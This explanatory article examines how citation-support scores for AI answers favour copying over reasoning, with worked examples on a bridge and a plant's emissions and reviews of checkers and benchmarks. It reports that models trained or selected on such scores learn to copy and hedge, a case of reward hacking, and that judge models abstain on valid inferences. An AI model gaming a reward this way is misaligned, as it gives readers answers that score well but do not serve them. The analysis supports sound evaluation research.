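# How citation-support scores reward copying over reasoning

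## What a citation-support score measures and how it is used

A citation-support score measures how far the sources cited in an AI-written answer back up what the answer states. Developers of search engines, chat assistants and research agents use such scores to compare systems, choose between draft answers, and train the models that write them. Usually, a grader splits the answer into statements, compares each one with its sources, and reports the fraction that the sources support. The score is meant to catch invented claims, and it does, but it also favours copying, because a sentence copied from a source passes almost every time and a sound conclusion that no source states may fail. Pressure to raise the score can therefore favour answers that restate, hedge or refuse over answers that reason.

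### From question to cited answer

Most systems that answer from sources use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search component fetches passages for the question from a collection such as Wikipedia or the open web. A language model then uses the question and passages to write an answer, with a marker after each statement showing which passages it is based on. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built a benchmark called ALCE for such systems. They split their collections into 100-word passages, partly because people can verify a short passage more easily than a whole web page. In their basic set-up, they gave the model the five passages that best matched the question. Each sentence of the answer generally counted as one statement and could have up to three citations.

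A system can also write first and look for sources afterwards. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on text generation with evidence. Of the approaches that draw on outside sources, 58% retrieve them before writing and 18% after. In 62% of the papers, the citation comes directly after the claim, so a reader can check the answer claim by claim.

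Readers have good reason to want this, since a language model states false things as fluently as true ones. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports on an analysis of Google's AI Overviews in which one claim in nine lacked support in the sources. Liu and colleagues found the same kind of fault in a 2023 audit of AI search engines. Yet few readers check the sources themselves. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% on every platform. They were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking, yet satisfaction was high. If readers mostly go by plausibility, the checking is left to an automatic score, so what that score counts matters a good deal.

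### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, defined Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), on which much later work builds. A system produces a sentence *s* and points to some parts *P* of a collection of documents. The sentence is attributable to those parts if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to *P*, *s*". This relation is what "support" means here. In practice, a pool of raters stands in for the idealised hearer. Rashkin and colleagues trained nine annotators and had five of them judge each example.

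The raters first worked out what a reply meant in context, before seeing the source. For example, if a user asked about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was at its release, and the system replied "he was 25 years old", the raters took this to mean that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. They then checked every piece of information in the reply against the source. The reply failed if the source backed only some of it or if the wording was misleading.

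In the Harrison example, the source gives a birth date, 25 February 1943, and a release date, November 1968, but not his age. The reader has to subtract to find it, but the statement still passes. The definition therefore allows inferred claims, which follow from the sources but do not appear in any of them. Rashkin and colleagues say explicitly that a statement may rest on arithmetic or on several parts of the collection at once. Some automatic graders in use today apply a narrower standard.

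### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao and colleagues turned the test into two measures. **Citation recall** is the share of statements that their citations fully support. A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined into a single text, support it, and 0 otherwise. **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support their statement, either fully or in part. A citation scores 0 if its statement scored 0 on recall, or if the cited passage is irrelevant, meaning that it cannot support the statement alone and the other cited passages support the statement without it.

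An invented answer about a bridge shows how to calculate a citation-support score. Passage 1 reads "The bridge opened in 1931." Passage 2 reads "The bridge, which Ada Holm designed, is 420 metres long." Passage 3 reads "The river floods most springs."

| Statement in the answer | Passages cited | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Holm designed the bridge. | 2 | 1 | 1 |
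| The bridge opened in 1931 and is 420 metres long. | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| The bridge carries 9,000 cars a day. | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the three statements have full support, so citation recall is 67%. Three of the five citations count, so citation precision is 60%. Passage 1 cannot support the sentence about date and length by itself, but its citation counts because the date would have no support without it. The passage about floods adds no support, so its citation does not count.

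A plain support score is looser than citation recall. It is the share of an answer's statements that the sources support, whether or not the right marker stands after each one. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, write it as

*R* = (1/*n*) × Σ **1**[*g*(*s*, *P*) ≥ κ]

Here *n* is the number of sentences in the answer, and *g*(*s*, *P*) is a model's estimate of the probability that the passages *P* support the sentence *s*. The bracket equals 1 when that estimate reaches the threshold κ and 0 otherwise, so the score depends on the model's estimates.

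### A checker in place of the human judge

Human raters are slow and expensive, so most scoring now relies on a checker, a model that judges whether a source supports a statement. Many checkers came from research on entailment, the relation in which a statement must be true if a given text is true. Gao and colleagues used an entailment model with 11 billion parameters. Its judgements matched human judgements 85.1% of the time on citation recall and 77.6% on citation precision. It did worse on precision because it could not register partial support.

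Human judgements of citation support are also uncertain. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared human judges with the language model GPT-4o on 45 submissions to a shared evaluation. The two disagreed mainly over partial support. An independent human who re-read the disputed cases agreed more often with GPT-4o than with the original judges, some of whose errors came from careless reading.

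Developers favor small checkers because they cost less to run. A short biography of 110 to 150 words can contain 26 to 41 separate facts, and comparing each fact with five documents takes between 130 and 205 checks. *MiniCheck* (2024) presents a checker with 770 million parameters that matches the accuracy of GPT-4 at about one four-hundredth of the cost. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents a commercial tool that returns a "support score" between 0 and 1 in under half a second, fast enough for a chatbot to filter its answers before anyone sees them. The tool treats each sentence as one claim and counts it as supported only if the whole sentence is supported. Given a text on the film *Titanic*, it scores the answer "Titanic was directed by James Cameron. It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" at 0.54. The second sentence gets no credit because Pitt was not in the film, even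 though Winslet was.

A high support score does not establish that a statement is true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging factuality and leave the quality of the source to other measures. If the passage about the bridge misprints the year, an answer that repeats the misprint has full support and is wrong. Correct answers also often lack support. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions from memory, then attached the best-matching passages. It produced nearly as many of the expected short answers as it did with passages in its prompt (38.3% against 40.4%), but citation recall fell from 73.6% to 26.7%. Many of the answers were correct but did not resemble any passage that the search had returned.

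### Two uses that put pressure on the score

A modest bias in a support score does modest harm when people use the score only to describe finished answers, but it does more harm when they use the score to select which answers to keep.

One such use is best-of-*n* selection. A system samples *n* answers to the same question, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that the method is widely used. Gao and colleagues applied it to citations by sampling four answers per question and selecting the one with the highest citation recall. The score determines which answer the reader gets but does not change the model.

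Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model. The model writes answers, each answer receives a reward, and an update makes answers like those that earned high rewards more likely. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) used citation recall and precision directly as rewards. A sentence earns a fixed bonus if its cited passages together entail it, and an equal penalty if they do not. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write long research reports, has a language model grade each cited claim at 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, and combines these grades with other signals. Pham and colleagues found that models learn to copy when the reward is simply the share of supported sentences.

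That outcome is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured score while doing worse at what the score was meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. They compare a true reward with a proxy, the stand-in that a developer can actually compute. The pair is hackable if there are two ways of behaving, π and π′, for which

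*J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π) < *J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π′) while *J*<sub>true</sub>(π) > *J*<sub>true</sub>(π′)

where *J* is the total reward that a way of behaving can expect to collect. Their illustration is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that all matter equally. If the proxy pays only for the attic, a robot that cleans the attic alone collects 1, and a robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen collects 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. No training is necessary for this to go wrong. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the same failure for methods that select among finished answers: past some strength of selection, the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising.

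### A plant, two sources and three answers

An example shows how a support score can become a proxy of this kind. According to source A, a plant emitted 400 tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 2023 and 300 tonnes in 2024. According to source B, the plant made 100,000 units in each of those years. A reader asks whether production became cleaner.

Emissions per unit fell by a quarter, from 4 kilograms to 3. Source A cannot establish this alone, because the plant might have emitted less by making less, and Source B does not mention emissions. The conclusion has joint support, which means that several sources support it together but none does alone.

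| Answer | Checker reads one source at a time | Checker reads both sources together |
|---|---|---|
| **Copied:** the emissions sentence from Source A and the output sentence from Source B | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| **Empty:** "The sources report the plant's emissions." | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| **Reasoned:** both copied sentences, then "Emissions per unit fell by a quarter." | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

A checker that reads one source at a time gives the lowest score to the reasoned answer, the only one that answers the reader's question. Best-of-*n* selection would discard it, and reinforcement learning on the score would make answers like it rarer. The reasoned answer contains everything in the copied one, so its lower score comes entirely from the one sentence it adds, which is the sentence the reader needed.

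Such checkers are in use. *MiniCheck* assumes that a single document can validate each supported claim, and it accepts a claim only if at least one document does so. The paper mentions that a user could combine several documents instead, but its datasets did not require this. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 100 research tasks for AI agents, breaks each report into pairs of one statement and one web address, and a model marks each pair as "support" or "not support". The extraction prompt in *ReportBench* (2025) likewise repeats a statement for every address cited after it. Scoring by pairs could lower the reasoned answer's score further. If its last sentence cites both sources, as it should, that sentence produces two failed pairs, and the score drops to 2 of 4.

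Other graders, including ALCE's citation recall and the reward in *DR Tulu*, join the cited passages before judging. If the checker can do the division, the reasoned answer then scores 3 of 3. This removes the penalty, but all three answers now score 100%, so picking the highest score does not favor the reasoned answer over the empty one.

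## Deciding whether a source supports an inferred claim

A checker that reads both sources about the plant together may still reject the conclusion about emissions per unit if its instructions don't allow it to do the division. Whoever writes those instructions has to decide how far a statement can go beyond the text and still count as supported. That decision can change a support score a lot even if the answer stays the same.

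### From quotation to probable explanation

Source A gives the plant's emissions for 2023 and 2024, and Source B shows that the plant made the same number of units in both years. An answer could use these figures to make claims ranging from restatements of the text to inferences that go far beyond it.

| Statement | What the reader has to add | Narrowest standard that accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Quotation:** "The plant emitted 400 tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 2023 and 300 tonnes in 2024." | Nothing | Same words |
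| **Paraphrase:** "In 2024 the plant released 300 tonnes of sulphur dioxide." | That "released" means "emitted" | Same meaning |
| **Arithmetic on one source:** "The plant's emissions fell by a quarter." | A subtraction and a division | Entailment by one source |
| **Joint support:** "Emissions per unit fell by a quarter." | The same arithmetic, with the output figures from Source B | Entailment by the sources together |
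| **Background knowledge:** "The plant did less to cause acid rain in 2024." | That sulphur dioxide causes acid rain | The sources plus common knowledge |
| **Probable explanation:** "The plant fitted better filters." | A guess at the cause | Plausibility |

An answer that contained all six statements would score 17% if the checker required the same words and 100% if it accepted anything plausible.

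If the sources are true, every sentence down to the one about emissions per unit must also be true. That sentence resembles its sources much less than the paraphrase does, but it is just as certain. The statement about acid rain is certain only for someone who knows some chemistry, and the one about filters could easily be wrong, since the plant might have switched to a fuel with less sulphur. A checker that judges support by resemblance to the text will therefore reject some conclusions that follow with certainty from the sources.

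If only paraphrases count as supported, checking is quick because a person can compare the statement with the source side by side, but every conclusion fails, even a sound one. If statements entailed by the sources together also count, sound conclusions can pass, but the checker must find the right passages and combine them correctly, and its mistakes affect the score. A standard that allows common knowledge is harder to define. A chemist would accept steps that a newcomer would not, so two careful raters may disagree about the same sentence. If plausibility is enough, the explanation about filters passes, and so do many of the fluent inventions that developers built support scores to catch.

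### What real instructions allow

Some developers already train models against a standard near the strict end. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to write long research reports and had a larger model grade each cited claim against the text of its sources. Under their instructions, a statement is fully supported when most of its information comes from the source snippet and "Statement and snippet parts are almost identical." Partial support earns half credit, as in *DR Tulu*.

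These two sentences set different standards. "Most of the information" allows a claim to include a detail that the source lacks, while "almost identical" concerns wording. "Emissions per unit fell by a quarter" shares almost no wording with either source, so a judge that followed the instructions literally could not give it full marks, even if it saw both sources.

Dropping the citation does not improve the sentence's score either. When a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needed one, and gives it 0 if it did. Zhu and colleagues write that reasoning steps need no citation, but the prompt they give the judge does not list them among the exceptions, which are introductory phrases, transitions, restatements of the question and summaries of claims already cited. The prompt also requires a citation for any number or comparison, and "fell by a quarter" contains both.

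The penalty is small in this system. Each claim's score combines citation recall and precision, so a partly supported claim with a relevant source gets 0.67. This lowers the average over the reasoned answer's three sentences from 1 to 0.89. That average makes up 60% of the citation reward, which makes up 20% of the total, so the conclusion lowers the total reward by about 0.013 out of a maximum of 1, or by 0.04 if the judge finds no support. Half of the total comes from a rubric, a list of criteria written for the question, and some criteria reward a comparison or a conclusion. If the plant question had five equally weighted criteria and one required the change in emissions per unit, meeting it would add 0.1. The same wording would do far more harm in a system that ranked answers by support alone.

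Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) set a much more generous standard in *From Evidence to Judgment*. They tested how models answer when retrieved documents disagree, and one of their measures counts the claims that the answer cites and a suitable document supports. Three judge models vote on each claim, and they may accept a document for any of seven reasons. For example, the document can state a fact that "entails or implies the claim", give a specific instance of a general claim, make a general statement that covers the claim, or cover a meaningful part of the claim's substance. Mishra and colleagues told the judges to lean towards inclusion when in doubt, and they describe the result as an upper bound on strict grounding.

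The conclusion about emissions per unit can pass under these rules. If no single document supports a claim, the judges consider whether any two support it together. They don't combine more than two, so the same conclusion would have failed if the output figures for 2023 and 2024 had come from separate annual reports, because it would have needed three documents. The rules also exclude claims that depend on outside knowledge or several inferential leaps, so the statement about acid rain should fail.

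The standard blocks a valid inference from three sources, yet it can let some unsound claims through. It allows a specific instance to support a general claim, so a judge could accept "Industrial plants are cutting their emissions" even though Source A describes only one plant. A document can also count as support if it lacks a qualifier in the claim, so "Emissions fell by a quarter after the plant fitted better filters" could pass with only its first half supported.

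In *Where did you get that?* (2025), a paper about tracing summaries back to their sources, annotators looked at one source sentence and its immediate neighbours, and marked a statement as supported if "some or all" of its information had support there. This rule is lenient toward partly supported statements, but it makes it hard to credit a conclusion that rests on two distant passages. The prompt in *SEVA* (2026) tells the checker to decide whether a claim is "attributable" to a source, but sets no standard for deciding. One worked example is a paraphrase that passes, and another is a claim about 12 countries that fails because the source has 8. Neither involves an inference, so a developer who used this prompt would not know in advance how the checker would treat one.

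A usable standard has to specify separately how much of a statement needs support, which steps of reasoning count, how many sources can be combined, and what the reader can be expected to know. A prompt can be strict on one of these points and lenient on another, so neither word describes it well overall.

### Rating more than entailment

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, object to measuring citations by entailment at all. In their example, an answer explains inertia and cites the script of a science-fiction film. The script supports the sentence, so an entailment test gives the citation a full score, although a physics book would serve the reader better.

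Their annotators see the question, the whole answer and every retrieved passage, including those the answer did not cite. They first correct each sentence's citations. They can delete a citation that misleads, repeats other evidence or is weaker than an available alternative, and add one that fills a gap or makes the sentence more credible. Then they rate the original citations from 1 to 5. A 5 requires full support with no unnecessary, misleading or missing citations. In a sample of 1,200 answers from four models, 62% of the ratings were 5. The most common correction was adding missing evidence, which made up 11.3% of all editing decisions, while removing a misleading citation made up 6.9%.

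Before rating anything, annotators decide whether a sentence comes from the retrieved passages, the question, the model's own knowledge or earlier sentences in the answer. They rate only sentences from the retrieved passages. The inferred claim "Therefore, an Oreo without the filling has 21.6 calories" follows from earlier sentences, so it isn't included in the score.

The reasoned answer about the plant would be scored only on its two copied sentences, so it would tie with the copied answer. This removes both the penalty for reasoning and the check on it. "Emissions per unit fell by half" could also go unscored, even if the arithmetic were wrong, because the category depends only on where a sentence comes from. Sentences derived from the rest of the answer made up 9.3% of the sample, and that figure includes refusals such as "I cannot find an answer from your documents," so calculations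 and refusals are treated the same way. The layout of the answer also matters, because without the two copied sentences before it, the conclusion would trace back to the retrieved passages, and annotators would have to rate it.

Xu and colleagues also automated the scheme with GPT-4o. For individual sentences, its ratings correlated at 0.731 with human ratings, against 0.409 for citation recall with an older entailment model. Some of that gap reflects the stronger model, since GPT-4o reached 0.607 with an earlier method that grades only support. The human raters also followed CiteEval's guidelines, so the comparison favours a metric built on them. It is good evidence that source quality and redundancy matter to people told to consider them, but weak evidence about inferred claims, many of which the scheme sets aside.

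### When the judge wants an explicit statement

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, November 2026) gives a closer view of inferences that people accepted and a model did not. The study tested a fact-checker on 293 claims. Of these, 193 came from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, two datasets of claims about Wikipedia content, and 100 came from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims that fact-checking organisations had examined. Annotators had already labelled the claims and recorded the evidence for their labels. A judge model with 9 billion parameters used the retrieved evidence to label each claim "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information". A program then checked the reply against validation rules and changed any verdict that failed them to "not enough information".

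The system returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. For 33 of them, the judge had all the annotated evidence, so a better search would not have found any more of the evidence the annotators relied on. The judge abstained on 15 of those 33. It gave a different verdict on the other 18, but a validation rule overturned it.

The 15 abstentions fall into four groups.

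| What the judge did not do | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infer a verdict from a stated property | 5 | Reject the claim that a film is horror because a passage calls it science fiction |
| Treat a dubious origin as a refutation | 4 | Reject a claim because it began on a satirical site |
| Take an arithmetic or evaluative step | 4 | Divide two stated counts to check a percentage |
| Accept an unusual paraphrase | 2 | Read "started living" as "was born" |

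Only one of the 15 cases involves dividing two counts. The others in its group involve a regional figure that does not exist, a list of provisions that the judge did not weigh against a qualitative claim, and rules that the judge did not classify as "very strict".

Two of the overturned verdicts involved joint support. In each, the judge correctly answered "supported" based on two passages together, and marked each passage as partial support. The program cancelled the verdict because a validation rule required at least one passage that supported the claim on its own. A checker that reads one source at a time makes the same mistake. Together with the division, that makes three cases of arithmetic or joint support among 293 claims.

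Many of the judge's other abstentions are defensible. A science-fiction film can also be a horror film, so the passage does not entail that the claim is false. The annotators relied on how people usually talk about genres. A satirical origin makes a story very likely to be false but does not prove that it is. These inferences are closer to the acid-rain and filter statements than to the division.

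Abstaining would also do less harm in a citation-support score. According to the annotators, 12 of the 15 claims were false. A fact-checker that abstains on a false claim misses a refutation, but a false claim gets no credit in a support score anyway. Only three of the abstentions were on claims that deserved credit: the percentage, one of the "started living" claims, and a negated claim that the annotators considered supported by a passage about an actress.

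These counts are too small to yield an error rate. Claude proposed the finer categories from the judge's justifications, and no human independently validated them. The split between 15 abstentions and 18 overturned verdicts, however, comes directly from the saved replies. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran the same system again with identical requests, 20 of the 293 verdicts changed, so a count of one or three could easily change in another run.

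The validation rules reduced the number of correct verdicts overall. Across all 293 claims, they overturned 24 verdicts, ten of which had been correct, and turned five wrong verdicts into correct ones. Most of the loss came from a rule for claims that report what someone said, which overturned ten verdicts, seven of them correct. The program applied this rule to a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states" because it mistook "states" for a reporting verb. The rules made almost no difference overall on the Wikipedia claims, but they reduced the number of correct verdicts on the real-world claims from 71 to 65.

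Larger judge models did not reach a verdict more often. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models from eight families identical evidence for the same claims. Annotators had marked 215 of these claims as supported or refuted, but each judge labeled between 17 and 82 of them "not enough information". A 9-billion-parameter model used that label least, for 17 claims. Two larger models from the same family, with 27 and 122 billion parameters, used it for 37 and 28. Nobody checked whether the evidence in this comparison was complete, so some of these abstentions may have been right.

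In a companion study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several judges the annotated evidence directly, mixed with passages about other claims. Out of 300 claims, the 9-billion-parameter judge was right on 186 and a 27-billion-parameter judge from the same family on 156. The larger judges abstained far more often and were no more accurate when they did reach a verdict. This looks more like a stricter standard of proof than a lack of ability, at least among these models, none of which is a frontier system. In the first study, Pavlíček and colleagues suggest that a prompt could state which inferences the judge may make, but they did not test such a prompt.

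### How accurate checkers are on inferred claims

*CryptoAnalystBench* (2026), a study of long answers about cryptocurrency, lists AttributionBench (2024) and ALCE among the early efforts to automate attribution checking. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey published in August, still describes scalable attribution checking as unsolved.

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge 624 pairs of a claim and a cited source. They planted errors in many of the claims, such as calling the Taylor series a finite sum when the cited calculus textbook defines it as infinite. The source supported the claim in 18.4% of the pairs. The judges' F1 scores for factual support, which combine precision and recall for the claims they passed, ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences were too small to rank the models. Six models,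 including two of the eight, had helped label the data. On the 115 factual-support decisions where those six disagreed, their individual rates of agreement with the final human label ranged from 43% to 67%.

Among judges with similar F1 scores, some accepted more bad citations and others rejected more good ones. Leung and colleagues warn that training on a judge's verdicts would reinforce the judge's bias. Their labels do not separate claims that a source states from claims that a reader must infer, so a judge could reject most valid inferences and still get a respectable score if inferences were rare in the test.

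*Beyond fabrication* (2026) shows how large the two kinds of error can be. The paper compares ways to check whether figures in articles by AI research agents come from the cited sources. A loose check, which looked for a matching value, accepted nearly every figure that came from the source, but also between 87% and 95% of those that did not. A stricter check also considered each figure's context. It was tested on 211 figures that a person had labelled, 158 as traceable to their source and 53 as not. It accepted 78 of the traceable figures, about half, and seven of the others.

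These figures measure whether a number can be traced to a source, which is simpler to judge than whether a conclusion follows. A calculated result is also harder to check because it may not appear in any source. Neither source about the plant contains "a quarter" or "25%", so a check that only looked for the number would reject the conclusion even if the arithmetic was correct.

### Which errors would settle the choice

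Strict judging rejects some sound conclusions, but it also keeps out appealing guesses. The claim about better filters reads as smoothly as the one about emissions per unit, and a citation after it would suggest that the source mentions filters. A judge that accepts whatever a source implies has to tell such guesses from sound inferences. Requiring nearly the same words as the source avoids that problem and makes the judge's decisions easy for a person to audit, which is part of the case for verbatim quotation. If a model's inferences are often wrong, a rule that blocks all of them may serve readers better than one that lets most of them through.

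Whether it does depends on two error rates, measured on inferred claims alone. The false rejection rate, *r*, is the share of valid inferences that the checker turns down. The false acceptance rate, *a*, is the share of invalid ones that it passes. The choice also depends on *v*, the share of the model's inferences that are valid, and on *c*, the harm of one false acceptance relative to one false rejection. A looser standard is better when

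*v* × (*r*<sub>strict</sub> − *r*<sub>loose</sub>) > *c* × (1 − *v*) × (*a*<sub>loose</sub> − *a*<sub>strict</sub>)

The left side is the gain from valid inferences the looser standard recovers, and the right side is the harm from the additional invalid ones it admits.

In *Beyond fabrication*, moving from the strict check to the loose one would recover about 80 traceable figures and admit roughly 40 more untraceable ones, so the loose check would be better only if a false acceptance did less than about twice the harm of a false rejection. For a medical dose or a legal deadline, most readers would say a false acceptance does much more harm than that. The two-to-one ratio is only illustrative, because part of the labelled sample deliberately included extra figures that the strict check had passed.

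A useful test for inferred claims would report both rates separately for each kind of step, from arithmetic on one source to probable explanation. It would pair each valid claim with a close but invalid one, such as "Emissions per unit fell by a third." It would also test each valid claim with one of its sources removed. Without Source B, the conclusion about emissions per unit has no support, so a checker that still accepts it is not relying on the sources provided.

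The companion study by Pavlíček and colleagues included such a condition. They removed the annotated evidence and left only passages about other claims, and the systems still gave verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been right, because a model can use facts from its training that the passages do not contain. Invented sources about an invented plant would rule out the use of such facts.

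With these error rates, a developer could set a different level of strictness for each kind of inference. A checker might handle arithmetic and joint support reliably but accept too many explanations, in which case the developer should credit the first two but not explanations. Checking a conclusion premise by premise could lower both error rates, because the checker could find the evidence and verify the reasoning in separate steps.

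## Reading benchmark scores: how much of the support is copying

A system can get a support score of 93% by drawing careful conclusions from its sources or by copying sentences from them. Readers can often tell which it did if they also know how much of the text is copied and how well the answers did on other measures.

### The 2023 audit of AI search engines

Early evidence that copying and good citations go together came from commercial products. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines in February and March 2023. The queries included Google searches, questions from Reddit, and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four annotators rated how helpful each answer seemed on a five-point scale, then compared its sentences with the cited pages. On average, citations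 fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

| Search engine | Citation precision | Citation recall | Perceived utility (1 to 5) | Similarity to cited text (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.62 | 28.6 |

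BLEU measures how many word sequences two texts share. Across the four engines, citation precision had a correlation of 0.80 with BLEU similarity to the cited text and −0.96 with perceived utility. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains both correlations. A page nearly always supports a sentence copied from it, but that sentence may not answer the question.

One of the All Souls questions asks whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society. The search results were mostly about biological evolution. Bing Chat replied that some researchers believe cooperation drives evolution while others name mutation and competition, taking the wording almost directly from two pages about biology. The annotators found that both citations fully supported their sentences, so the answer had perfect citation precision even though it did not address society.

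The engines also struggled when the answer had to be worked out from several facts. They often strung together related facts from different pages instead. Asked how many Grammys Beyoncé has won without Destiny's Child, for example, an engine might report her total and the group's first award without calculating the answer.

The correlations are much weaker evidence than these examples because they come from only four systems. Four pairs of values from two unrelated, normally distributed quantities would show a correlation of at least 0.80, positive or negative, one time in five, and at least 0.96 one time in 25. The link between copying and precision also depends entirely on Bing Chat. Among the other three engines the correlation is about −0.4, since perplexity.ai had the lowest resemblance to its sources and the highest precision of the three. The correlation between precision and utility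 is still about −0.8 without Bing Chat, but the utility ratings of all four engines are within 0.28 points of each other.

Perceived utility is also a poor guide to quality. The annotators rated each answer before they checked its citations, so a fluent answer with no support could get a high rating. YouChat got the highest rating, although its citations fully supported only 11% of its sentences.

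The audit therefore shows that copying can produce excellent citation scores on a useless answer, but not how much copying raises scores in general. Measuring that effect requires comparing systems that differ in how much they copy but are otherwise similar.

### Comparing systems at the same level of copying

The simplest measure of copying is copy share, the fraction of an answer's words that lie inside word-for-word matches with the sources. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, pair it with a measure called copy density, which gives more weight to long matches:

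copy share = (1/|*A*|) × Σ |*f*|  and  copy density = (1/|*A*|) × Σ |*f*|²

Here |*A*| is the number of words in the answer, and |*f*| is the length of each matching fragment. A 20-word answer that contains one copied run of ten words has a copy share of 50% and a copy density of 5. If the ten copied words are scattered one at a time through the answer, the copy share is still 50%, but the density drops to 0.5. Both measures can be computed from the answer and its sources alone, so anyone who audits a search engine or research agent could report them beside the citation scores with little extra work.

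An answer with a high copy share can still contain reasoning. The reasoned answer about the plant's emissions has two copied sentences totaling 25 words and a seven-word conclusion. If only the conclusion is in the model's own words, the copy share is 78%. To interpret the support score, a reader needs to know whether it would stay high without the copied part.

Researchers who study automatic summaries met this problem before citation scores became common. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) asked whether new methods for making summaries more faithful to the source article made the writing more accurate or just increased copying. They sorted the human-written summaries in a training set into four equal groups by copy share and trained the same language model separately on each group. The resulting four control models copied to different degrees and had no special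 training in accuracy. Annotators then judged each model's summaries of 200 articles.

The curve of faithfulness against copy share for the control models shows how much faithfulness a system can gain from copying alone. A new method deserves credit only for how far its score is above that curve at the same copy share. Ladhak and colleagues call this difference effective faithfulness.

On Gigaword, a dataset of news headlines, the control models had copy shares of 50%, 61%, 74% and 87%. Annotators judged 72%, 80%, 87% and 89% of the models' output faithful, respectively. The comparison below uses straight lines drawn between these points.

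| System | Copy share | Judged faithful | Curve at that copy share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, trained on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

DAE trains a model only on the words of each summary that an automatic checker accepts, and Loss Truncation drops the training examples that the model fits worst. Both beat the ordinary model by three or four points, but they also copied more and still fell short of the curve. Ladhak and colleagues' own selector picks, from the four control models' summaries, the least copied one that a trained checker accepts. It beat the ordinary model by less than a point, but with far less copying. With only 200 articles, differences of one or two points could easily be chance, and even the selector's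 lead is small.

Ladhak and colleagues got a stronger result when they used human judgements to choose the least copied faithful summary from the four available, with faithfulness reaching 98% at a copy share of 64%. So the control models could usually produce at least one accurate summary with less copying than the ordinary model, but it was hard to tell which one it was.

The same correction works for cited answers. Suppose a developer trains four control models on one set of questions and sources, and that they have these scores:

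| Copy share of the control model | Support score |
|---|---|
| 30% | 70% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 70% | 88% |
| 90% | 96% |

System A has a support score of 93% and a copy share of 85%. At that copy share, the curve is at 88 + (15/20) × 8 = 94, so System A is one point below it. System B has a support score of 82% and a copy share of 40%, where the curve is at 75, so System B is seven points above it. A leaderboard of raw scores would put System A 11 points ahead, even though it does slightly worse than a model that copied just as much and had no training in accuracy.

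A reader without control models can get a rough answer from the share of sentences copied whole. Suppose that this share is 85% for System A and 40% for System B, that the other sentences are authored (written by the model itself), and that 99% of copied sentences pass the checker. Copied sentences then account for about 84 of System A's 93 points, which leaves about 9 points from the 15% of sentences that are authored. About 59% of System A's authored sentences therefore have support, compared with 71% for System B by the same calculation. The comparison could still be unfair to System A if it writes its own sentences only where the sources are hard to use.

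Both corrections treat all uncopied text alike. "In 2024 the plant released 300 tonnes of sulphur dioxide" and "Emissions per unit fell by a quarter" each lower the copy share, but only the second tells the reader something new. System B might therefore just be good at finding synonyms. Comparison with control models also removes only part of a checker's bias against unfamiliar wording. The bias lowers the scores of both the tested system and control models that paraphrase, but if only the tested system draws conclusions, the checker may still penalise it more.

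### Why copied text scores higher

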